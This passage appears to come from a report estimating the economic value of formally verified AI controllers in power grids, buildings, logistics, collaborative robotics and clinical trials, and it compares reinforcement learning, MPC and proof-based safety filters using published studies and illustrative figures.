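Schulte and colleagues tuned MPC and two RL algorithms on five simulated problems and trained each RL algorithm five times. MPC performed best on four of the problems, including a stirred-tank reactor for which its model had the wrong reaction rates. On the reactor, the better RL algorithm's cost function value was 1% higher than MPC's. RL performed best only at balancing a pole on a moving cart when the track exerted forces missing from MPC's model, and its average cost function value there was 8% lower.

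They also devised a quick check of whether RL is worth trying. It compares MPC in simulation with a version that knows every disturbance in advance. For the reactor, perfect foresight lowered the cost by only 0.3%, so a learned controller had almost nothing to gain. If foresight helps a lot, the check then looks for a pattern in the model's errors that a network could learn. With random noise added to the pole problem, foresight lowered the cost by 88%, but the errors had no pattern, and RL did not beat MPC. The check took nine minutes for the reactor, while tuning and training the better RL algorithm took two and a half hours. On larger systems the check is slow, and it exceeded a two-hour limit on one with ten measured outputs.

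RL may do better when it starts from existing expertise. Brandner and Lucia simulated a reactor that makes polymers in batches. MPC with an exact model finished the batches fastest. Of 288 networks trained to control the reactor directly, only 58 completed all 50 test batches, and the best of them was slower than a hand-written recipe and broke the limits in 1.54% of the states it passed through. They then let RL choose only the settings in the recipe, such as how quickly to increase the feed. These controllers were on average more than an hour faster than the fixed recipe and broke no limits in the tests. This is promising for plants whose models are too complex for MPC, though 50 simulated batches without a breach do not prove that a controller will always stay within the limits.

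Learning can also improve MPC itself. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) used RL to adjust an MPC controller and improved its performance, whereas a neural network trained from scratch performed far worse than even the unadjusted controller. In *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), a learned terminal cost reduced tracking errors by 77–86%. But the baseline MPC had no terminal cost, so a longer horizon or a terminal cost derived by hand might have achieved some of the improvement.

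The apparent gain also depends on the baseline and the specification. Liebeskind and colleagues compared MPC with two RL algorithms on a simulated house with a heat pump. When all three had the same high penalty for discomfort, the RL controllers used about 15% less energy than the house's simple existing controller but at most 2% less than MPC, and they allowed about twice as much discomfort as MPC. Replacing the penalty with strict comfort limits raised energy use by 7% under MPC and by 30% or more under RL. A study that gave one controller strict limits and the other a penalty would mostly measure the effect of that difference. The controllers with strict limits still broke them at times, partly because some tests began with the house outside the comfortable range.

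*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) tested each method in a real house for about a month, in different winters. After adjustment for weather, MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy and RL 20.9% compared with ordinary thermostat control. The difference was far from statistically significant, and RL kept the house 0.8 °C cooler on average, which led to three complaints from the occupants. After further adjustment for indoor temperature, MPC saved 11.3% and RL 8.0%, but this difference was not significant either.

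RL had a clearer advantage in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the system in another house would take about nine days with MPC and six with RL. For a company that installs controllers in thousands of similar buildings, saving three days on each could be worth more than any difference in energy use. A verified controller would keep that advantage only if the proof did not require engineers to build a detailed model of each house.

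## Estimating the value in electricity and other energy systems

A guarantee is worth money to a grid operator, as it is to a reactor owner, because it lets equipment run closer to a limit. Grid operators load transmission lines below their physical capacity because any line or power station may fail without warning, which immediately shifts its share of the power onto the others. The usual rule, N-1 security, requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Operators also pay power stations to stand by as reserve. They could hold back less line capacity and reserve if they knew more precisely what would follow each fault, so a proof with a tighter bound on the worst outcome would free some of that capacity.

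### A transfer limit worth £24 million a year

As an illustration, suppose wind farms in the north of a country sell power to cities in the south over lines that can safely carry 5 GW, even if any one line fails. The operator holds back 10% of that capacity to cover errors in its measurements, forecasts and model of the grid, so it schedules at most 4.5 GW. If a proof shows that a 6% margin is enough, the operator can schedule up to 4.7 GW, which is 200 MW more.

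The extra capacity is worth nothing while the lines have room to spare. When they are full, the operator has to pay wind farms in the north to turn down and gas plants in the south to turn up, and each megawatt-hour (MWh) that can cross instead saves £40. If the lines are full for 3,000 hours a year, the saving is

200 MW × 3,000 hours × £40 per MWh = £24 million a year

Several things have to be true for the operator to get this sum:

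- Uncertainty sets the margin. If a rulebook fixes it, or if the wires would overheat above 4.5 GW, a better bound releases nothing.
- At least 200 MW of cheap power is waiting in every one of the 3,000 hours. If half of those hours have only 100 MW waiting, the saving falls to £18 million.
- No other limit lies just behind this one. If voltages in the south become unacceptable at 4.55 GW, only 50 MW more gets through, worth £6 million.
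- The regulator accepts the proof as a reason to change the margin.
- Nothing cheaper would free the same capacity. Better forecasts, or sensors that measure the temperature of the lines, might justify part of the reduction.
- Blackouts do not become more likely. If a blackout costs £1 billion, an extra 2.4% chance of one each year cancels the whole saving.

Even if all of this holds, the 200 MW gain may not be due to the AI. It comes from a better bound on what happens after a fault, and a conventional controller with the same bound would release just as much.

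### What Britain spends on balancing its grid

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, spent £2.7 billion balancing the grid in the financial year 2024–25, according to pv magazine. Thermal constraints (limits on how much power the lines can carry) accounted for £1.7 billion of this and for 13.5 million MWh. That volume rose by 81% in a year, partly because engineers took Scottish lines out of service for upgrades while the wind was strong.

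Dividing the cost by the volume gives about £126 per MWh, three times the figure in the example. At that price the freed 200 MW would save £76 million a year instead of £24 million. But £126 is a national average, and the saving on one group of lines could be well above or below it. Over twenty years, discounted at 5%, £24 million a year is worth about £300 million today, and £76 million a year about £950 million. In its August 2024 call, Dalrymple's programme sought application areas worth billions of pounds.

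A saving of £24 million a year, or £2 million a month, would also be hard to detect, because British balancing costs vary by much more than that for reasons unrelated to any controller. NESO's *Monthly Balancing Costs Report* (2026) shows the cost of keeping voltages within limits rising from £22.1 million in April to £34 million in May, because low demand left fewer power stations running that could help. Costs other than constraints, which include reserve, fell from £81.4 million to £61.5 million. June's total was £302 million, which was £24 million above the benchmark in NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026). An operator that compared costs before and after installing a controller could easily miss the saving, or find one that did not exist. Switching back and forth between the old and new margins, as the grinding mills did with their controllers, would give a more reliable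 answer.

Most of the savings would go to users of the grid rather than to NESO, the operator, because NESO recovers its balancing costs through a charge on those users. The energy regulator does, however, consider these costs when it assesses NESO's performance. NESO's *Balancing costs* says that some measures need extra investment elsewhere in the system, and that some balancing costs replace charges customers would otherwise pay in another form, so not every pound saved on balancing comes off bills.

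The value of a freed megawatt could also change a lot before a controller is verified. LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026), a consultancy's forecast, puts constraint costs at £1.8 billion in 2025 and cites a worst-case projection by NESO of £7.4 billion by 2030. If the saving in the example grew in proportion, it would reach about £99 million a year. The same forecast finds that a package of pricing reforms could cut the 2030 costs by up to 60%, which would remove most of that value. The return on investing in a verified controller today therefore also depends on grid construction and reform being slow.

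### How tight the proved bounds are

Whether a proof could support a 6% margin is a separate question. Much of the research on verified neural networks for grids concerns *optimal power flow* (OPF), the calculation that chooses each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading anything. The full version, AC-OPF, includes voltages and is hard to solve, so operators often use a linear approximation, DC-OPF, which treats every voltage as fixed. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the solution almost immediately, but following its answer may overload a line.

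Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate how bad the answers of such a network could get. Each neuron in their networks passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so they could describe it with an on/off variable. This turned the network into a mixed-integer program, which standard optimization solvers can handle. A solver then searched for the pattern of demand that causes the largest overload, with each load varying between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and stopped once it had proved that no pattern in that range was worse.

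They did this for DC-OPF on seven test grids of 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The worst violations averaged 8.1% of the grid's maximum load and reached 23.5% on the 118-bus grid. They were on average 6.7 times larger than the worst among 100,000 sampled cases, so testing alone would have badly understated them. An operator who had to allow for violations this large would need wider margins than before.

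The results were better on the 57-bus grid, where the solver proved that the neural network could never overload a line. The worst cases also lay at the edges of the demand range, so a network performs much better if engineers train it on a wider range than it will be used on. On three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the range reduced the bounds to less than a fifth of their original size. But all of these proofs assume a fixed grid layout, so they don't cover N-1 security, which is about what happens when a line drops out.

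Later work extended the bounds to AC-OPF. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calculated a rough bound on the worst violation during training and penalised the network for it. After training, they calculated a tighter bound with a slower method. The table shows how far voltages could go beyond their limits in networks that predict the voltage at every bus. The unit is the grid's nominal voltage, and the normal range is about 0.95 to 1.05.

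| Grid | Worst of 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proved bound, without penalty | Proved bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The improvement is large, and it raised the training time for the largest network only from 20 hours to 28. However, a bound of 0.35 still permits voltages far outside a range only 0.1 wide. The bound is loose, so the true worst case may be much better, but an operator can rely only on what the proof establishes. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operating constraints, meaning that they obtained a bound for each one, though the network may still violate them. They acknowledge that 0.35 may need to come down before widespread use.

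The penalty also made the network's predicted voltages less consistent with the actual demand at each bus. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch was 10.5% without the penalty and 15.1% with it. A small error in voltage can imply a large error in power, especially on short lines with little resistance to flow. In an example by Giraud and colleagues, an error of 0.01 in voltage becomes an error of 50 in current, in the corresponding units. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) reports that small voltage errors also led to large violations of the power balance in four differently built networks. Giraud and colleagues avoid this problem in a second design, where the network sets only the generators and a conventional solver computes the rest. Its answers always balance, but the researchers could not prove bounds on its line flows.

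These networks are also unlikely to make electricity cheaper directly. Engineers train them to copy a conventional solver, and the costs of their solutions came within 4.2% of the solver's. If a country spends £10 billion a year on generation (an illustrative figure), solutions that are 1% more expensive waste £100 million a year, four times the gain from the 200 MW. The networks' advantage is speed. Those that predict every voltage were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the solver, and the second design was 40 to 140 times faster. An operator could use that speed to check far more possible faults, or to use AC-OPF where it now settles for DC-OPF. Operators might get much of the benefit without a proof, by using a conventional program to check the network's solution before applying it.

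Grid size is less of an obstacle for simpler models. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from neural-network verification to a grid with 8,316 buses and thousands of possible line failures. The method carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the calculation step by step, much as the gatekeeper did for the tank's temperature. On small grids, its bound on the economic benefit of the best schedule was on average within 4% of the true value. The paper bounds a conventional problem with no AI controller, and it relies on the DC approximation.

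*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes AC-OPF among its test problems, but sets a less demanding test than Giraud and colleagues did. Entrants have to show that violations stay within a tolerance when demand varies around a single pattern known to have a solution. A grid operator would need the result for every pattern of demand that might occur on the grid.

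None of these networks controls a grid from second to second. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) comes closer to a verified controller. It adds a filter to an existing controller. The filter changes the controller's commands as little as possible, and only when frequency or voltage is about to leave its safe range. Before the system runs, a separate program calculates a region that contains every state the filtered grid could reach, and checks that all of it is safe. The paper demonstrates this on two standard test systems, the larger with 39 buses. The proof covers only smooth changes, so it leaves out equipment that hits a hard limit or switches on or off.

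### What the Iberian blackout cost

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, as Digital Substation reports.

Estimates of the blackout's cost vary widely. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reports the Spanish government's preliminary upper limit of €800 million. Half of that was lost consumer spending, about a third of which returned within two days. Deccan Herald's *Post blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025) gives an estimate of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP, from Spain's main business lobby. EPRINC (2025), an energy research foundation, cites the investment bank RBC's estimate of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion and attributes seven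 deaths to the blackout. CaixaBank Research estimated a much smaller effect of 0.02 percentage points on annual growth, which would be roughly €320 million.

To turn such a loss into a yearly value, an analyst has to multiply it by a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the peninsula would otherwise suffer a blackout like this once every 20 years and that a verified controller would prevent a quarter of them. With losses of between €0.8 billion and €4.5 billion, the controller would be worth €10 million to €56 million a year. That is comparable to the gain from the transfer limit, but it would go mostly to shops, factories and households. The probability is close to a guess, because no blackout of this kind had happened in Europe before.

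### Whether a verified controller would have prevented it

The blackout began with voltages that were too high. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Some generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel that Europe's grid operators and regulators set up to investigate, describes the sequence. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 MW disconnected near Granada. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces a second after that. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current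 connections to France and Morocco. Emergency systems automatically disconnected customers. This helps when power is short, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further.

A better controller would have had few means of responding. Many Spanish wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not react to voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff did not have time to switch in the rest by hand. An automatic controller that controlled the reactors might have connected them soon enough, but a simple relay that responds to high voltage could provide much of that benefit without AI or a proof.

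The specification could also have been wrong. Spain's upper limit on its 400 kV network was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect. A controller with a valid proof that the voltage would never exceed 435 kV could still have kept the grid just below that limit, where a small disturbance was enough to start the cascade.

The world model would have been harder still to get right. The panel found that many generators' protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the system, and that small household solar units also dropped out. A model based on the rules would have been wrong about when generators disconnect, the most important fact on the day. Engineers could not easily have corrected it. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), investigators with a legal mandate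 were still waiting for some data from Spanish companies half a year later.

A sound over-approximation could have dealt with this by allowing for every plausible protection setting. With so little automatic voltage control available, the verifier would probably have failed to prove that the grid was safe. Engineers could then have traced the failure to the shortage of voltage control and corrected it before the blackout. This might be the most valuable use of formal methods on a grid, and it requires a model and a verifier but no AI controller.

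In their present form, the methods described above would not have found the problem. Those based on DC-OPF treat voltage as fixed. Giraud and colleagues include voltage but look only at steady conditions, not at a chain of events lasting seconds. Albustami and colleagues follow voltage over time but exclude switching, and the blackout was a cascade of generators switching off. According to ENTSO-E (2026), existing technology can already deliver the panel's recommendations, which include better monitoring and closer coordination between companies. A verified controller should get credit only for reducing the risk that would remain after those measures.

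### Cooling and heating

A proof is less necessary for learned control of heating and cooling than for learned control of the grid, because temperatures usually change slowly enough for a simple safeguard to work. If a learned controller makes a bad decision in a data centre, the ordinary thermostat can often take over before the servers overheat. The Iberian grid, by contrast, separated from France 24 seconds after the first major disconnection.

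Learned controllers have already saved energy in buildings without formal verification, as in the field trial by Mulayim and colleagues. Verification would not itself have saved more energy in that trial. It might have prevented the cold rooms that occupants complained about, but a stricter lower limit on the thermostat might have done the same.

As an illustration, consider a data centre whose cooling system uses 4 MW on average, at £80 per MWh. The yearly bill is £2.8 million, so a learned controller that saves 10% is worth £280,000 a year, whether or not it is verified. Suppose a proof then allows the operator to keep the servers one degree warmer, which saves another 3%, or £84,000 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 10%, the proof is worth about £520,000. For the proof to pay off at a single site, the world model, the verification and all later updates must together cost less than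 that. A company with fifty nearly identical sites could share these costs among them if the same proof applied to all.

### ARIA's energy and telecoms projects

In its August 2024 call, Dalrymple's programme suggested several uses on the grid, including matching supply to demand in real time, stabilising the grid's phase and planning new transmission lines. It also proposed keeping models of the network up to date as households install solar panels. This is relevant to the Iberian case, where investigators had trouble establishing how small generators had behaved.

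The call's proposal for telecommunications was to decide in real time how radio masts allocate their directional beams and channels, to save energy. A cheap backup is often available, since a mast can return to its normal settings if service gets worse. A proof would be worth most where even a brief loss of service is unacceptable, such as on a network that carries emergency calls.

The first phase of these projects was due to end in March 2026. ARIA asked the teams for test problems, data, evaluation methods and a credible route to deployment. An economic estimate needs all of these, but none is a measured saving. The products planned for the second phase were to rely on general-purpose tools from the rest of the programme. However, according to the web page of Dalrymple's programme, ARIA has cancelled the £18 million branch that was to develop the machine-learning tools and has turned the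 original applications branch into a new one. Energy teams that had planned to adapt those tools to a grid would now have to find them elsewhere.

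## Estimating the value in manufacturing and logistics

In manufacturing and logistics, the value of a proof depends mostly on what happens when the controller makes a mistake. A bad delivery route or production schedule usually costs money, and someone can often correct it the same day. A bad decision about a robot arm, a chemical reactor or a vehicle can injure someone before anyone has time to react. Companies guard against such injuries with fences, speed limits and supervisors, which slow production or add to its cost. A proof that let a company remove some of these safeguards could pay for itself.

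### Route planning at UPS

UPS uses an operations research system, ORION, to choose the order in which each of its 55,000 American drivers makes the day's 140 to 160 stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of building and deploying it at $295 million. They expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it, or roughly $5,500 to $7,300 per driver. By December 2015 it had saved $320 million. These are the company's own figures, though a finance group with no stake in the project verified them. The savings are relative to routes that drivers chose themselves with the help of earlier planning software.

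The first version failed because its routes changed from day to day, ignored how the van was packed and relied on inaccurate maps. The team then kept each route closer to the one the driver was used to, and corrected the maps with GPS data. Preparing a route, which included correcting its data and training staff, took six days on average. The original estimate was 17 days, which made the project hard to justify. At an illustrative $400 a day, preparing 55,000 routes would cost $132 million at six days each and $374 million at 17 days each, which is more than the whole project cost. A verified controller would need a model at least as accurate, so preparing it would cost a similar amount.

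A proof could show how much ORION's routes might still improve. ORION improves routes by trial and error because exact methods took too long, so it provides no bound on how far its routes are from optimal. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers still find better routes than ORION does. However, proving a minimum cost is ordinary operations research and involves no AI controller.

A proof could also guarantee that routes obey certain rules. ORION discourages left turns on busy streets by penalizing them when it compares routes. If UPS wanted to ban them, a short program could check each finished route before the driver set off, whatever method had produced it. A guarantee against late deliveries would be harder because it depends on traffic. ORION may choose a route that misses a delivery window if the route's other advantages outweigh the penalty. Under a strict rule and a pessimistic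 traffic model, some vans would have no valid route. The driver still watches the road, so a planning error is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Pharmaceutical supply chains

A bad supply-chain plan for medicines can leave patients with a spoiled vaccine or no treatment. ARIA therefore funded SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), a project led by the software start-up HASH. During 2025, HASH held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It published its findings in ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

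HASH found that planners keep much of their reasoning in their heads or in spreadsheets. They guard against uncertainty with spare stock and extra schedule time, which work like the reactor's safety margin. Many distrusted AI recommendations they could not trace and often repeated the analysis by hand, so the AI saved them no work. A guarantee could therefore save money by reducing the buffers and the rechecking.

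Suppose a company holds eight weeks' stock of a medicine, worth £8 million, and that holding it costs 15% of its value each year in storage, expiry and capital. If a proof shows that six weeks' stock keeps the risk of a shortage below an agreed limit, the company saves £300,000 a year. Standard inventory formulas can often justify a similar cut, so the proof would add value only in situations that those formulas handle badly. In a post for Ink & Switch, a research lab, HASH's chief executive Dei Vilkinsons gives the example of a supplier failure, a port closure, an equipment outage and a surge in demand that all happen together. A model can include this combination even if it never appears in historical data. But the guarantee would then depend on the combination's probability in the model, which is hard to estimate without data.

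Vilkinsons also describes a delayed vaccine shipment that is warming towards its temperature limit. The controller can let it continue, pause it in cold storage, reroute it or send replacement stock. It tries to minimise waste, delay, cost and the risk of a shortage. It must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment, or choose an action that makes overheating more likely. Ordinary release software can enforce the first rule by blocking the batch. Only the overheating rule needs a world model, which must cover the weather, the routes and the container.

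The largest sums in ARIA's report are €4 billion a year for vaccines wasted in Europe's cold chain and more than $35 billion a year for temperature-related losses across the global pharmaceutical industry. Both come from the healthcare data company IQVIA and cover all such losses, not just those a verified controller could prevent. Other figures, such as 10–20% more throughput from "smart manufacturing", are for digital tools in general. HASH reports no measured savings of its own.

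HASH expects companies to start with shared data, alerts and forecasts, then let AI recommend actions, and only then automate decisions. Each step is useful by itself, so the proof adds less value. As an illustration, suppose a distributor loses £10 million a year to temperature problems. Alerts save £3 million of this, and unverified AI recommendations that a person approves save another £1 million. If a verified controller that acts automatically would save £4.5 million in total, it adds only £500,000 to the £4 million already saved.

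HASH planned to run pilots with multinational companies in 2026. According to the web page of Dalrymple's programme, ARIA has since dropped the second funding round for physical applications, though HASH is still working with industrial partners.

### How far a robot must stay from people

Where people and robots share a space without a fence, factories often use *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors detect how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a formula for the protective distance S that amounts to

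S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v·t_r + ½v·t_s + C

Here v is the robot's speed, v_h the speed of an approaching person, t_r the time the sensors and brakes take to react, and t_s the time the robot then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person can walk before the robot stops. The next two are the distances the robot moves before and during braking. C allows for measurement errors and for an arm that reaches into the zone before the scanner detects it. The usual worst-case walking speed is 1.6 m/s.

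Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and an allowance C of 0.25 m. Its data sheet guarantees that it stops within 0.40 seconds under any load. A proof for the loads and movements in this cell reduces that bound to 0.25 seconds.

| Part of the protective distance | Data sheet | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.88 m | 0.64 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
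| Robot braking | 0.20 m | 0.13 m |
| Allowance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| **Total** | **1.48 m** | **1.17 m** |

If the worker stays 1.48 m away, the stronger guaranteed braking lets the robot move faster. The formula permits up to 1.37 m/s, even allowing for the longer stopping time at that speed. Suppose the robot spends 8 seconds of each 20-second cycle travelling 8 metres and the other 12 seconds gripping and fastening parts. At the higher speed, the travel time falls to 5.8 seconds and the cycle to 17.8 seconds, so the cell makes about 12% more parts per hour. If each extra per cent of output is worth £3,000 a year, the gain is £36,000 a year, or about £220,000 over ten years discounted at 10%. The gain disappears if the worker, or the next machine on the line, cannot keep up.

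A technician might get much of the same benefit by measuring how quickly the robot stops with its actual load. The proof would add certainty about positions and loads that the technician did not test.

The assumed walking speed matters even more than the brakes, because the person's walking accounts for well over half of the original distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. That speed would cut the distance in the example to 1.04 m without any change to the robot, but the robot might then hit someone who walked in at a normal pace. Companies may also need more room than the formula suggests. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that the distances in the robot safety standard are minimums,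 which companies have to increase to suit the sensors and the risk analysis.

### Verified robot motion near people

The formula requires the robot to stop before any contact. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, use a less restrictive specification, under which a robot arm may touch a person but only too gently to injure them. Their system, SARA shield, works much like the tank's gatekeeper and backup controller:

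1. It takes the next short movement that the robot's planner wants and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates everywhere that the arm and each part of the person's body could be before the arm stops, assuming that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s.
3. If the arm and the person cannot meet, the movement goes ahead. If they can, it goes ahead only if the arm's kinetic energy would be below the injury limit for that body part. The limit is generally stricter where the arm could trap the person against a table or between two of its own parts.
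4. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

As with the tank, the planner itself could be a learned controller.

To measure the effect on productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated how far a moving robot would have travelled along its path under each safety method, compared with a robot under no restrictions. The table gives the results for a robot with a blunt tool.

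| Safety method | Share of unrestricted progress | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, assuming any contact could trap the person | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

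On a real arm, SARA shield preserved 93.7% of the robot's progress, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. Verification therefore reduced progress by only 6 to 7%. Much of the improvement over earlier verified methods came from permitting harmless contact in the new specification, which raised the share from 59.2% to 82.3%. The fixed 1.17 m zone is a poor baseline because the participants worked right beside the robot throughout. A factory with such a zone would arrange the work so that people rarely entered it.

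In collision tests, every force and energy that Thumm and colleagues measured was within its limit. But the proof covers only the initial impact, so a separate system has to limit any squeezing afterwards. The proof also assumes that sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and delay, and that nobody moves into the robot in a way that causes harm. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, which a factory would have to buy or replace with scanners or depth cameras.

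*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain. In a simulation of just over four hours, its controller completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task, while a standard separation monitor completed 41. However, the controller reached only 93% of its target points, while the monitor reached all of them. The paper states that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but the method assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. In a test with a real arm, the robot sometimes moved towards a person who was already closer than the minimum distance. SARA shield avoids this problem by allowing for every human movement up to 1.6 m/s, which gives a safe overestimate of where a person could be as long as nobody runs or lunges.

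### Whether factories want the extra output

Bajrami and colleagues tested a simpler way to increase output in two working factory cells, using neither a proof nor an AI controller. Cameras recorded where people walked over several shifts, and a program used the recordings to compare protective zones. A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but passers-by trigger more stops. In one cell, the program recommended reducing the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

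Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any other companies. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety set-up that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a gain of this size alone is not enough to persuade companies to adopt such a system. They also cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation.

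The sample is small, and worries about data protection also deter companies. Still, it suggests that operators may not adopt verified controllers as soon as the extra output is worth more than the equipment costs. Adoption is more likely in new cells, which need a risk assessment anyway.

### The robot-factory objection

One critic of the Open Agency Architecture, the proposal from which ARIA's programme grew, found it implausible that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which the critic saw as roughly the minimum AI would have to deliver to be useful. The critic had in mind a factory designed by a superhuman AI, so a proof would have to cover its machines and software, and perhaps the robots it made.

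The studies above don't refute the doubt about feasibility. SARA shield covers one type of hazard around one arm, and assumes that the surrounding tables and walls stay where they are. In a factory, forklift trucks move things around, a worker who steps back from one robot may step towards another, and a software update can lengthen a reaction time on which a proof depends. Even if engineers proved each cell safe separately, small doubts about the models would add up across the cells, as they do from minute to minute for the tank. With 200 cells and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that any given cell's model is dangerously wrong (illustrative figures), the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 2% a year.

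The claim about usefulness is weaker, at least for operators. A company can install one verified cell, which pays off if the extra output is worth more than the cost of the sensors, model, proof and new risk assessment. SARA shield shows that such a cell can keep more than 90% of the robot's progress while people work beside it. But the Open Agency Architecture was meant to make very powerful AI safe to use, and for that purpose the objection remains strong. A robot arm proven not to injure the person next to it could still assemble a dangerous product.

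## Estimating the value in clinical trials and biomanufacturing

Unlike a worker hit by a robot arm, a patient who takes a useless medicine usually can't tell that something has gone wrong, because people get better or worse for many other reasons. Regulators therefore require statistical evidence that a drug works before it goes on sale, and close control over how the manufacturer makes it. In a clinical trial, a guarantee limits how often the rules for judging the results would lead to a false conclusion. In a drug factory, it keeps a physical process within limits, as it does for the heated tank.

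### The guarantee that trials already carry

In a typical trial, doctors assign patients at random to a new drug or to a control, such as a placebo, and compare the two groups. Even if the drug does nothing, one group will do slightly better by luck. Regulators cap the chance of a *false positive*, a finding that a useless drug has an effect. The usual cap is 5%, split evenly between false findings of benefit and false findings of harm.

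Regulators typically want the cap to hold in the worst case, not just on average. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) gives several reasons, including that companies could otherwise profit from testing poor drugs. Suppose a trial costs £50 million and approval would be worth £2 billion. If 2.5% of useless drugs pass, a company that tests one can expect to break even. If 4% pass, it can expect a profit of £30 million.

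The cap is harder to prove for an *adaptive* trial, which changes in response to early results under rules that the researchers fix in advance. It may stop early, drop a treatment or assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better. Such trials can save time and spare patients an inferior treatment, but each extra decision gives researchers another opportunity to mistake luck for a treatment effect.

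### How a second look raises the error rate

If researchers run 1,000 trials of useless drugs, each with 1,000 patients, and test the results only at the end using the 5% threshold, about 50 trials give a false positive. If they also test after 500 patients and stop any trial that passes the same threshold, about 50 trials stop there. About 50 would pass the final test if all 1,000 trials ran to the end, but about 17 of those have already stopped. The other 33 are new false positives, so the total is about 83 and the error rate is 8.3%.

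A *stopping boundary* restores the cap by making each look stricter. The researchers divide the difference between the groups by its standard error (its typical size from luck alone) and compare the result with a threshold, which is 1.96 for a single look at 5%. *interAdapt* (2014), a tool for planning adaptive trials, sets the threshold at look k to

c_k = e(n_k/N)^δ

Here n_k is the number of patients so far and N is the maximum. The planner chooses δ, and the software finds the value of e that keeps the error rate within the cap. The table gives calculated results for the two-look trial.

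| Rule | Threshold after 500 patients | Threshold after 1,000 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.96 | 1.96 | 8.3% |
| Half the error budget for each look | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.3% |
| Boundary with δ = 0 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 5.0% |
| Boundary with δ = −½ | 2.80 | 1.98 | 5.0% |

The last rule raises the maximum number of patients very little. Suppose a single-look trial with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works as well as its maker hopes. With the δ = −½ boundary, a two-look trial needs at most 1,007 patients for the same chance. It stops halfway about 31% of the time, so it uses about 850 patients on average. Statisticians worked out boundaries like these decades ago, and a two-look trial can use them without AI or formal verification.

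### Designs too complex for a standard formula

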